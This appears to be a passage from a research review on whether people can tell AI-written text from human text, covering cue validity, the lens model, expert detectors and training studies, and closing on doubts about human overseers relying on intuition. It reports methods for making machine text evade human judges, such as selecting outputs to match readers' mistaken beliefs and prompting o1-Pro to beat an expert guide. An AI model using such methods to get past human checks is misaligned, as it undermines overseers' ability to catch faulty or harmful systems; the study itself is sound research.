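People's explanations of their verdicts on GPT-4's answers were partly accurate as a group, but this does not show that any one person's explanation was true. Suppose half the participants judge by typing errors but say they judged by length, while the other half judge by length but say they judged by typing errors. Every explanation is false, but when the researcher averages across participants, the group appears both to use the two features and to report using them, so the explanations seem to match the verdicts perfectly.

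Zhao and colleagues could not rule this out, because each person made only one judgment, which isn't enough to show which features that person relies on. Their weights are also correlations. If answers with more typing errors also tend to be more informal, people may respond to the informality but mention the errors, and it can be hard to separate the two effects with a regression.

Testing whether a judge's stated reason affects their verdicts would take many verdicts from that judge and some control over the texts. Suppose a teacher says they recognize machine essays by the absence of typing errors. A researcher could prepare 100 essays in two versions, one clean and one with a few errors added, and have the teacher judge one version of each, chosen at random. If the teacher says "machine" much more often for the clean versions, typing errors affect this teacher's verdicts, whoever wrote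 the essays. If the rate is the same for both, the stated reason has little effect on the teacher's decisions.

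## Whether the signs people cite are good evidence

A teacher who says an essay looked machine-written because it had no typing errors may be accurately describing what led to the verdict. But the accused student wants to know whether machines really make fewer typing errors than students do, and how many fewer. Cue validity is how strongly a cue separates machine output from human output. It is a property of the texts, so researchers can measure it without consulting judges, then compare it with what judges do.

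### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed a framework for this comparison in the mid-twentieth century. People often can't observe the fact they want to know, such as whether a patient has cancer or a machine wrote an essay, so they infer it from cues, each of which goes with the fact only some of the time. Brunswik compared the cues to a lens between the fact and the judge.

Each cue has one correlation with the truth, which is its validity, and another with the judge's verdicts. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) gives both for the amount of detail in a statement. Liars give somewhat fewer details than truthful people (a correlation of −0.20 between detail and lying), and judges suspect people who give few details (−0.37 between detail and being judged a liar). Judges have the direction right but rely on the cue more than its validity justifies.

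To handle many cues at once, a researcher fits one regression that predicts the truth from the cues and another that predicts the judge's verdicts from the same cues. Accuracy, expressed as the correlation *r* between verdicts and truth, is then roughly

*r* = *R*ₜ × *R*ᵥ × *G*.

*R*ₜ measures how well the cues predict the truth. *R*ᵥ measures how well they predict the verdicts, and is high for a judge who uses the cues consistently. *G*, the matching index, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and is high when the judge gives each cue about the weight that best predicts the truth.

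Suppose *R*ₜ is 0.8, *R*ᵥ is 0.5 and *G* is 0.9. Then *r* is 0.36, and the judge is right 68% of the time if half the texts come from machines and the judge has no response bias. A judge who reads every cue backwards, with a *G* of −0.9, is right 32% of the time. If the cues barely predict the truth, with an *R*ₜ of 0.1, the judge with a *G* of 0.9 falls to 52%, and better beliefs about the cues would hardly help.

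The full equation adds a term for whatever the researcher didn't measure. A judge who responds to a valid feature missing from the list will be more accurate than the product suggests. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) similarly warns that a poor match between a judge's stated reasons and the weights in such a regression can mean that the judge lacks insight, but also that the judge was inconsistent or perceived something other than what the researcher counted.

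### Profiles from dating, lodging and job sites

The best-known study of cues to machine writing, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), dates from before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers collected self-introductions from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and Guru, a site for freelancers. They trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to write Airbnb profiles and its successor GPT-3 to write the other two kinds. In three main experiments, 4,000 people each read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them machine-written, and rated each one from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written".

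Accuracy was between 50% and 52% on all three sites. Half of the people judging dating profiles could earn a $3 bonus, on top of a $1.40 fee, for getting at least 9 of 12 right, but they did no better. Half of the people judging freelancers learned the right answer after every profile, and they did no better either.

People agreed with each other slightly more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so their verdicts weren't random. Jakesch and colleagues inferred that people shared some mistaken rules. They used participants' stated reasons and standard measures of language to build a list of about 180 features. They narrowed the list to 15 and fitted one regression to the verdicts and another to the texts' true sources. The table shows ten of the 15. An odds ratio above 1 means that texts with more of the cue were more likely to be judged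 AI, in the first regression, or to be AI, in the second. A ratio below 1 means that they were more likely to be judged human or to be human.

| Cue | Odds ratio for the verdict "AI" | Odds ratio for being AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Conversational words | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
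| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 (no reliable link) |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 (no reliable link) |
| Length of the profile | 0.90 | 1.08 (no reliable link) |

Judges were right to suspect nonsense and repetition, though they should have given repetition much more weight. They read four other cues backwards. Bad grammar, rare word pairs and long words made them suspect a machine but were more common in human profiles, while contractions made them think of a person but were more common in machine profiles. Several of the cues they relied on most, such as talk of family, did not distinguish the two. Participants had also cited some of these cues when explaining their judgments, saying that family details or "I" and "we" suggested a person. They may have described their reasoning truthfully, but those cues were bad evidence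 of whether a person had written the profile.

Good and bad cues nearly cancelled out. The alignment formula that Zhao and colleagues used for explanations gives about 0.08 when applied to the logarithms of all 15 pairs of odds ratios. This is only a rough substitute for *G* because it ignores correlations between the cues.

Jakesch and colleagues also showed that the profiles contained signs people could notice. They had 1,300 other people mark profiles as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without asking them who wrote the profiles. A rule that called a profile AI whenever at least a third of its readers found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the judges. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because the rule pooled two or three readers per profile and each judge worked alone.

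False beliefs explain only part of that gap. The regression on the cues predicted the judges' verdicts just 57.6% of the time, so the shared rules had a weak hold on any single verdict. As correlations, 58.8% and 57.6% are roughly 0.18 and 0.15. If those are near the true values of *R*ₜ and *R*ᵥ, a perfect match would have given *r* = 0.027, or about 51% correct. Judges would have had to adopt the right rules and also apply them every time. (One regression for thousands of people counts disagreement between judges as inconsistency, so individuals may have been steadier than this suggests.)

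### Choosing text to fit people's beliefs

If the regressions had identified what people really respond to, a machine could use those cues to fool people. Jakesch and colleagues tested this in three further experiments with about 200 people each. They generated many new profiles with the same models and used software trained on the earlier verdicts to pick the ones people would probably take for human. One of the chosen freelancer profiles begins, "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two."

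People judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.6% of ordinary machine profiles and 51.7% of profiles that people had written. For selected freelancer profiles, where the researchers combined two kinds of selection software, the share reached 71%.

This is better evidence than the table, because the prediction held for new people reading new texts. It doesn't show which cue influenced them, since the software selected on all of the cues together. It does show that the deception didn't require a better model, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not improved since the main experiments and the researchers changed only which of the models' profiles people saw. A text that seems more human may therefore reflect its readers' beliefs more than any advance in the model.

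Simply asking a model to sound human may work less well. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and another language model. Judges identified 38.7% of them as AI-altered when the model was told just to refine the post, and 44.6% when it was told not to sound like AI. Posts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 altered under the second instruction were among the easiest to catch, at 52.6%. What a model writes when asked to sound human may not match what readers think sounds human, which Jakesch and colleagues had measured directly.

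### Newer texts and other kinds of cue

Later studies have found similar problems with much better models. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) found that readers of online health advice used flawed rules about grammar, much like those readers used in 2023, and often took signs of emotion as proof of a human author. The machine-written advice about diabetes contained such signs and misled them.

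People who judge pictures have similar trouble. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), about 43% of human participants ticked the eyes on a checklist of signs they had used. Those who ticked eyes or abnormal text appear to have done slightly worse than those who didn't.

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, tested whether people judge more accurately when they name their cues. They gave 214 people 500 texts in ten genres, half by humans and half by several language models, and kept 7,943 verdicts after quality checks. Annotators could justify each verdict by selecting descriptors from a prepared list. Those who chose descriptors such as monotony or a lack of coherence tended to answer "AI-generated", but using the descriptors had very little effect on accuracy, which was about 59% overall. The texts'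 measured linguistic features had no robust effect on the verdicts after the researchers corrected for testing many features at once.

A teacher who cites "monotony" has therefore shown that the verdict follows a common pattern, but has given little reason to think it is correct. People may also have picked the descriptor after deciding, as Clara did with the repeated openings in the mushroom passage. The descriptor would then match the verdict however they had reached it.

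How well a cue indicates AI writing can depend on the setting. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) examined the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for flagging text as AI-generated, and asked students what makes writing seem so. A mismatch between the text and its setting often prompted suspicion, and no fixed set of features did so everywhere. Neat headings, for instance, are normal in a manual but odd in a message to a friend. If cues do depend on the setting, anyone who applies a list of signs from one setting to another will accuse people who merely write in an unexpected style.

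Language models also make errors of this kind when asked to judge. *Represented but misread* applied the lens model to their verdicts on short chat messages and found matching indices between −0.49 and −0.61 for four models, including versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Three of them treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI, although the human messages contained more of both. People made the same mistake about long words in 2023. Asking a chatbot for a second opinion could therefore make an accuser more confident without providing any more evidence.

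### When both writers had a chatbot

Cue validity assumes that each text has one true label, human or machine, but much current writing has no single label. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces about remote work with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet available in a side panel. About half saw a notice warning that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission. In 1,999 comparisons, 251 judges read a piece by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer and chose the one "written by a human". The judges were not told that both writers had access to a chatbot.

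Most writers had pasted in much of the chatbot's text. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy of something Claude had written, the median piece scored 0.95 in the warned group and 0.98 in the unwarned group, so the question had no fully correct answer for most pairs. Judges chose the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time. When they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, the figure rose to 57% or 58%.

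Tabach compared the two groups on six features of style, including contractions, first-person words and variation in sentence length, found no clear difference, and concluded that judges noticed something these features missed. There may be a simpler explanation, because one of the warned writers wrote both pieces alone, without sending Claude a message. Comparisons involving those pieces therefore did have a better answer, and judges picked those pieces in 133 of 178 comparisons. Without this writer, the preference for warned writers falls to 52.1%, and a test that treats every comparison as independent gives a p-value of about 0.07.

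Even that test overstates the strength of the evidence because the 1,999 comparisons reuse only 41 pieces, a problem Tabach acknowledges for the main result. The experiment is weak evidence that a warning makes people's writing seem more human, but better evidence that judges will name a human author, sometimes confidently, when a machine largely wrote both texts.

### The comparison with lie detection

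Psychologists have studied a similar task, lie detection, for much longer. In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 24,483 people who judged whether statements were lies or truths without special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, identifying 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. These rates give a d′ of about 0.2. The judges also leaned slightly towards answering "truth", much as many judges of machine text lean towards answering "human".

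*The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) pooled 18 samples and found almost no correlation between judges' confidence and their accuracy, with an average of 0.04. Judges were more confident when they believed a message, whether or not it was true.

*Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* objects that such correlations show only whether more confident people are better judges. Each judge could still be more accurate when more confident, and the paper's analysis found that high-confidence decisions were more accurate. But Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2022), in *The confidence-accuracy relation*, reanalysed 12 studies with 2,817 participants using several measures, and found no relationship between confidence and accuracy on any measure.

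Signal detection theory suggests why the results conflict. With a d′ of 0.2 and no bias, a judge should be right about 52% of the time when the evidence is half a unit from the cut-off and 60% when it is two units away. A study could easily miss a difference that small.

Researchers have offered two explanations for such low accuracy. Judges may rely on the wrong cues, or liars may give off few cues worth relying on. Hartwig and Bond used the lens model to decide between them, combining results from earlier studies:

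0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93.

The cues predicted lying poorly (0.36) and verdicts better (0.63), and the two sets of predictions matched almost perfectly (0.93). With perfect matching, accuracy would have risen only from 0.21 to 0.23. If lies had been as predictable as the things people judge in other fields (0.80 on average), accuracy would have risen to 0.47. Hartwig and Bond concluded that people fail mainly because liars and truthful people behave so alike.

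The 0.93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond could not calculate it within any one study and had to work backwards from averages over different sets of studies. Using their medians instead of their weighted averages for the two predictabilities gives about 0.75. They note that it would be between 0.73 and 0.86 if unmeasured cues matter as much as they usually do in other fields. Their accuracy figure also can't describe single verdicts, for which 54% correct is a correlation of only 0.08. Many of the studies averaged the verdicts of many judges, which removes much of the noise. Still, more direct evidence supports the same conclusion. In 25 samples where researchers had measured both, the cues that went with lying also tended to go with being disbelieved, with an average correlation of 0.72.

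The signs of lying that people cite are much worse evidence than the signs they actually use. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief about liars in 51 of them was that they avoid eye contact or otherwise change their gaze. Looking away is not a valid sign of lying, and eye contact was only weakly related to verdicts (−0.15). Judges responded far more to whether a speaker seemed competent (−0.59) or gave a plausible account (−0.47). An investigator who writes "he wouldn't look at me" may therefore be giving a worthless reason for a verdict that was based on better evidence.

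### Weak cues or wrong beliefs

Machine text often contains strong cues, so the weak cues that explain why people miss lies don't explain their errors here very well. Zhao and colleagues' regression used such cues to pick out the human answer in most pairs, even against GPT-5, while people still relied on length, an outdated cue. The two automatic detectors that Kalashnikova and colleagues tried were right 88% of the time on texts that people judged correctly about 59% of the time. Those texts therefore contained enough information to do better, though some of it may lie in statistical patterns that no reader could notice.

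Feedback helps to show whether valid cues are too faint to notice or people are misreading a visible cue, because learning the right answers should do little good in the first case but help in the second. Feedback did help the Czech participants in the study by Milička and colleagues, so their mistake about readability looks like a false belief that can be corrected. It brought no such gain with the freelancer profiles written by GPT-3, where each participant saw only 12 profiles, one at a time, and the valid cues were faint. Kalashnikova and colleagues also found a learning effect too small to matter.

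People can do well without much help when the difference between human and machine writing is large and easy to see. In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2023), 42 students read ten survey answers written by people and ten written by ChatGPT 3.5 and then reworded by another program to evade detectors. The students were right 76% of the time. The human answers were easy enough for an 11-year-old, while the machine's needed a college education, and the rewording had left odd fragments such as "Therefore." as a whole sentence. Twenty texts are too few to say which of these differences the students used.

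So both faults occur, and the share of each depends on the model. The 2023 profiles had faint cues that people also misread, while the Czech texts had a strong cue that people took as a sign of the opposite. A forger can also move a text from one condition to the other by removing a valid cue or planting one that people wrongly trust.

The remedy depends on the diagnosis. Hartwig and Bond advise making liars easier to tell apart rather than teaching judges what to look for. In one experiment they describe, every participant had touched a briefcase, leaving fingerprints, and some had stolen a wallet from it. When interviewers asked about the briefcase before mentioning the fingerprints, liars often contradicted the evidence. Jakesch and colleagues similarly propose giving machines an "AI accent" that readers would recognise without training. This could work for companies that want their systems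 recognised, but a forger would have no reason to use it.

### What a valid cue is worth when machine texts are rare

Even a cue that judges read correctly can support a bad accusation. Suppose a phrase appears in 30% of machine texts and 10% of human ones. That threefold difference makes it a better cue than most in the table above. Suppose also that machines write 10% of the essays handed in at a school.

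Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-made and 30 of those contain a certain phrase, as do 90 of the 900 essays written by students. A teacher who flags every essay with the phrase flags 120. Only 30 of these, or 25%, are machine-made, so three of every four accusations would be false.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of texts that are machine-made. If half the essays were machine-made, an essay containing the same phrase would have a 75% chance of being one of them. Most experiments use an even mix, so a cue that performs well in the laboratory can do much worse in a school. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) raises the same issue about research on lies, which also usually uses even mixes.

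A second cue of equal strength would raise the 25% to 50%, and a third would raise it to 75%, but only if the cues were independent, which they usually aren't. Careful editing, for example, leads to fewer typing errors, smoother sentences and more formal words, so a teacher who counts these as three separate signs is largely counting one sign three times.

Human verdicts have the same weakness as single cues. Judges of the LinkedIn posts labeled 43% of the AI-altered posts and about 22% of the human ones as AI. At those rates, on a site where one post in ten was AI-altered, about 82% of the posts they labeled as AI would be human. The judges might well become more cautious if they knew how rare AI-altered posts were, but people outside experiments seldom know this.

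Outside experiments, it is also hard to prove that an accusation was false. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studied Amazon reviewers who accuse books of being machine-written, but did not establish whether they recognise AI text or wrongly accuse human authors. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for survey answers written by a language model. They suspected six participants whom the main automatic checks had not flagged, but the checks can also be wrong, so those six may still have used a model.

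Experiments can show whether these signs are good evidence because the researchers know who wrote what. In the 2024 Turing test, one interrogator was certain that a human partner was an AI because the partner was slow and guarded. Those signs would be strong evidence only if people rarely behaved that way, but many people type slowly or keep personal details from strangers. The mistake did the partner no harm, but a student accused on similar grounds could lose a grade.

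## When intuition about machine output becomes a skill

An accusation deserves more weight when the accuser is good at recognising machine text, and a few people are very good at it. Most judges in the experiments so far did little better than chance, though they often felt sure. Research on firefighters, nurses and forecasters helps explain the difference by showing when experience produces skill and when it produces only confidence.

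### Regularity, practice and feedback

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition when they began work on *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they found that they agreed on most points. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. Both treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in memory that supplies the answer.

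Experts can recognize a pattern without knowing which cues they are using. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could spot dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, but at first they couldn't say how. When researchers asked the nurses about particular cases, the researchers found a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. A judge of machine text who says "I can just tell" may therefore have a real skill.

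This kind of recognition requires an environment with stable regularities and enough practice to learn them, with prompt and accurate feedback. Burning buildings and sick infants give warning signs, and the people who deal with them soon find out whether they were right. Share prices give almost no such signs, because any public sign of a rise would already be reflected in the price. The regularities can be statistical, as in poker, where a good player still loses many hands.

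Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which infected the patients he suspected. Teachers have a milder version of this problem. They seldom hear about the machine-written essays they let through, so their record looks better to them than it is.

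People can't tell from a feeling of certainty whether these conditions hold. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, whatever its quality, so several weak signs that agree can produce a strong conviction. Skilled and unskilled intuitions also feel the same to the person who has them. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling persisted.

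Machine text seems to have regularities. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) measured 284 features of English texts from people and from 30 language models, in ten domains. Classifiers that used only these features separated human from machine text well across models and domains. But a human reader needs cues strong enough to notice, whereas a program can combine hundreds of faint ones in the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein give this consistency as a main reason why formulas beat people when cues are weak.

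### Five people who could tell

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) wanted to know how good human judges can be. They took articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, such as *National Geographic*, and had a language model write a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle and approximate length. Judges received batches of 30 human and 30 machine articles in random order and usually had a week to finish one batch. For each article they gave a verdict, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a paragraph of explanation, without ever learning which verdicts were right.

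The August 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote the machine articles in the first batch. Four judges who didn't use language models for writing caught 56.7% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.1, close to guessing. Another five, who often used language models for writing or editing, caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3% or 4%, for a d′ of about 3.2. Yet average confidence was 4.03 in the first group and 4.39 in the second, so an editor comparing a judge from each group could hardly have told from their confidence which one to believe.

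The judges' explanations suggest that the experts had learned which particular words GPT-4o overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the other judges suspected any fancy or unusual word. The other judges also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, although the reverse is true, and they took a neutral tone as a sign of AI.

The five experts then judged four more batches of new articles. The table shows the percentage of machine articles each expert correctly identified.

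| Machine articles from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 | 97 | 87 | 90 | 93 | 93 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 80 | 100 | 97 | 93 | 94 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 | 87 | 93 | 100 | 93 | 95 | 100 |
| o1-Pro | 97 | 90 | 17 | 100 | 93 | 79 | 97 |
| o1-Pro, told to sound human | 90 | 87 | 0 | 100 | 93 | 74 | 100 |

The majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, which o1-Pro had written. Of the automatic detectors that Russell and colleagues tried, only the commercial program Pangram did about as well.

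Russell and colleagues paid the experts $45 each to list the clues they looked for, and compiled the lists into a guide. For the last batch, they told o1-Pro to write articles that would get past a reader who was following the guide. Four of the five experts still caught most of the articles. Either o1-Pro couldn't follow all of the advice, or the experts were using cues they hadn't listed. GPT-4o, which judged the same articles with the guide in its instructions, caught one of the 30.

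### The expert who stopped catching machine articles

Annotator 3, a copyeditor who used ChatGPT every day, judged 54 of the 60 articles correctly in the first batch, all 60 in the second and 58 in the third. OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, during the study, and Russell and colleagues added articles from its Pro version in the fourth batch. Despite this record, Annotator 3 caught only 5 of those 30 articles (16.7%). The only article Annotator 3 flagged as machine-written in the last batch was written by a person.

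Annotator 3's explanations suggest that the verdicts changed because o1-Pro wrote informally, using contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually", which the annotator took as signs of a human author. None of the annotator's explanations in the second and third batches mentioned formality, but 66.7% did in the fourth and 83.3% did in the fifth. Judges may be wrong about what moved them, but these mentions rose just as the verdicts changed, which makes the account more believable.

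At first, Annotator 3 failed partly because of a response bias toward "human". In the o1-Pro batch, Annotator 3 flagged no human articles and correctly flagged five machine ones, which still implies some sensitivity, with a d′ of about 1.2 compared with 2.6 in the first batch. On the articles that o1-Pro had written to sound human, d′ fell to about −0.3, so Annotator 3 could no longer tell them from human articles. These figures are rough because each comes from 60 articles.

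The experts' average confidence fell from 4.48 on the paraphrased articles to 4.21 on those from o1-Pro, and 15.1% of their ratings in the last batch were at the bottom of the scale. But four of the five judged about as well as before, so their lower confidence was mostly a sign that the work was harder. The average can't show whether the one who was failing felt less sure than the others.

### What the selection and the vote conceal

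Russell and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of human ability, so they selected judges for skill. In a pilot study with five people, only a freelance editor who used language models daily did well. To find similar people, they gave five difficult articles to ten experienced editors and writers who frequently used language models. Five of the ten judged at least four articles correctly. Those five then judged the rest of the first batch, and four reached the required score of 90%.

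The 92.7% detection rate in the first batch therefore comes from the test the experts had to pass to be included. The later batches are better evidence, since they played no part in choosing the experts, and the average detection rate stayed high until o1-Pro. But only about half of the frequent users who took the screening test became experts. The rest may still have been better than average, because the five screening articles had fooled most of the pilot group. The study shows that some people who edit machine text for a living can recognise it very well, which is a narrower claim than its title makes.

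Five experts are also too few to estimate reliably how common a collapse like Annotator 3's would be. The observed rate is one in five (20%), but the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 72%.

The majority vote hides the collapse almost completely. The experts' average detection rate fell from 93% to 74%, but the vote stayed at or near 100% because only three of the five had to be right. If the experts' errors on the last batch were independent, the vote should have caught about 97% of the machine articles even with Annotator 3 failing. If Annotator 2 had failed in the same way, all three of the others would have had to be right, and the vote would have caught about 84%. A third failure would have brought it to zero. The vote works well when experts look for different things, as these did, but it would give little protection against a model that removed a cue most of them shared.

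Few schools or publishers can pay five experts to read every text. One that hired only Annotator 2 would have relied on a judge who mistook 12% of human articles for machine output overall, and 30% in the batch with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Whether using AI is enough practice

Russell and colleagues' experts probably met Kahneman and Klein's second condition before the study, although they got no feedback during it. Someone who edits a chatbot's drafts knows a machine wrote them, so every draft is a labelled example. A teacher may read just as much machine text without knowing which essays contain it.

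This may help explain why studies disagree about experience. In the Czech experiment, Milička and colleagues asked participants how often they worked with AI, on an eight-point scale from "every day" to "never", and the answers didn't predict accuracy in either group. The margins of error still allow the odds of a correct verdict to differ about threefold between the two ends of the scale. But Russell and colleagues' experts had about 16 times the odds of their other judges, and frequent use in general can't have made that much difference among the Czech participants.

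The type of use seems to matter more than the amount. One of the four unsuccessful judges in the study by Russell and colleagues worked in finance and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama daily, but not for writing. The Czech study's question about use didn't distinguish people who edit machine prose from those who ask for recipes or code.

The texts differed too. Russell and colleagues' machine articles were complete and averaged between 625 and 816 words, so an expert could look for the tidy, uplifting conclusions that give many of them away. The Czech participants saw fragments of about 100 words, few of which can have contained a conclusion, so even a practised editor might do poorly with them.

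Other evidence of individual differences is weaker. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants as a group couldn't distinguish news texts written by humans from texts written by six language models, including GPT-4o. But people who said they were familiar with fake news identified the source more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake", apparently because they were tired.

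Even real expertise has limits that the expert may not notice. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and give the example of auditors who are good with accounts receivable but much less good at spotting signs of fraud. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 19 judges who all worked or studied in language technology and judged texts in their native languages. Their average accuracy was 87.6% across nine languages and 11 models, including GPT-4o and Qwen-turbo. On Arabic news, accuracy was 92.7% in one collection and 100% in another, but it was 50.1% on tweets in Arabic dialects, with machine versions by GPT-4o and Qwen2. On Vietnamese texts, it was 80.3% for news and 50.7% for Wikipedia articles.

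Some of these gaps come from differences in the task, because the judges of Arabic news compared two texts while the judge of tweets saw one at a time. Many of the figures also come from a single judge. Wang and colleagues suggest that tweets are hard because they are short, and that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data contains so much of it. If so, no amount of practice would make a reader reliable on such texts, because the texts lack the regularities a reader would need to learn.

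People who know a subject well still need practice with machine text to recognize it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of earlier studies, describes experienced running coaches who often couldn't tell whether a person or a machine had written a half-marathon training plan, and university lecturers who did only slightly better than chance with academic prose. Coaches find out whether a plan works for a runner, but they don't get practice in identifying who wrote it that way.

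### What training adds

If intuition improves through practice with known answers, researchers should be able to provide that practice. Early attempts with text were discouraging. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that training raised accuracy on texts by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to only about 55%. According to Milička and colleagues, that experiment tested written advice, labelled examples and comparisons of paired texts, and only the examples helped significantly. Their own participants, who got feedback after every pair, were more accurate than that on texts by GPT-4o.

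Most recent training experiments have used faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary people and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. The face generator StyleGAN3 made the fake faces. In about five minutes of training, people saw six fake faces with visible faults, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and then judged ten faces with feedback.

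| Group | Fakes caught, untrained | Fakes caught, trained | d′, untrained | d′, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary participants | 31% | 51% | −0.49 | −0.07 |

Untrained ordinary participants found the fakes more convincing than real faces. Trained ones caught many more fakes, but their d′ was only about zero, which means they were guessing. Part of the increase in fakes caught came from a greater willingness to answer "not real". Trained super-recognisers could tell fakes from real faces modestly better than chance. Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also tested people immediately after the training.

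Training can also make people too suspicious. Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, randomly assigned 184 people to a training session or a coffee break midway through the experiment. The fake faces came from StyleGAN2 and a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator. Trained people did moderately better overall because they caught more fakes, but they also rejected more real faces than the coffee group. *Generative AI literacy training improves intelligence analysts' discrimination* (2026) reports the opposite pattern among 32 analysts judging real and AI-generated images. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, and most of the gain came from real images, which they had been too ready to call fake. A training course therefore needs separate scores for real and fake items.

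Teaching people to look for visible faults becomes less useful as generators improve. Fraudsters can also avoid pictures with obvious flaws, as the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) notes. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, therefore taught people to use their overall impression of a face. PetaPixel's *You’re Trying to Spot AI-Generated Faces Wrong* (2026) lists the relevant qualities as distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. This could work because, according to earlier research summarised by Gray and colleagues, generated faces tend to look more average and less memorable than real ones, and untrained people mistake this for a sign that a face is real. The training teaches people not to misinterpret this cue,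 much as feedback seems to have done for readability in the Czech experiment.

There is little evidence about how long such gains last. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) reports that a short training programme was still effective 20 days later. This is encouraging evidence that people remember what they learned, but whether those lessons remain accurate depends on how the image generators change.

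### How long a skill survives new models

Some cues stop working after a single model release. In Russell and colleagues' study, 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's included someone called Emily or Sarah, and Annotator 1 was the only expert who noticed. o1-Pro tended to use the names of real people, so the cue didn't work on its articles. Annotator 2, who relied heavily on overused words and had never used Claude, did worse on Claude's articles, though others who were new to Claude had no trouble.

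A similar loss occurred with faces. In an earlier study, super-recognisers detected StyleGAN2 faces at better than chance, but Gray and colleagues' untrained super-recognisers did no better than chance on faces from its successor. For text, Zhao and colleagues' participants were worse at recognising GPT-5's answers than GPT-4's. Both comparisons used different people at each stage, so they show that the task got harder but not how quickly a practised judge adapts.

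Other cues may last longer. Wang and colleagues' judges found more concrete numbers, names, places and dates in human texts than in machine texts. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the AI models Opus 5.5 and Sol explained their verdicts on 2,432 documents and also cited precise factual and technical details as a sign of human ideas. This only hints that the cue has survived, because the paper records what the models cited and doesn't treat those features as reliable evidence. GPT-5's explanations often got a cue backwards, and newer models may also be repeating what they have read about AI writing.

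GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are among the most recent text models that researchers have tested on human judges. To measure how fast a skill decays, researchers would have to test the same judges on each new model, and Russell and colleagues' study comes closest to doing so. Four of their five experts kept their skill over a few months and three models. Annotator 3 lost it at the first model of a new type, missing 25 articles in the fourth batch. This judge had no way of finding out about those misses, and missed all 30 articles in the fifth batch.

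## The argument against resting oversight on human intuition

When Annotator 3 stopped recognising machine-written articles, the only consequence was a bad score in an experiment. Overseers, the people whose job is to catch bad behaviour by AI systems, do similar work, but a miss by one of them could let a faulty or harmful system through. The results so far on confidence, reasons, hindsight and skill give grounds for doubting how well overseers can do this work by intuition.

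### Where people are the safeguard

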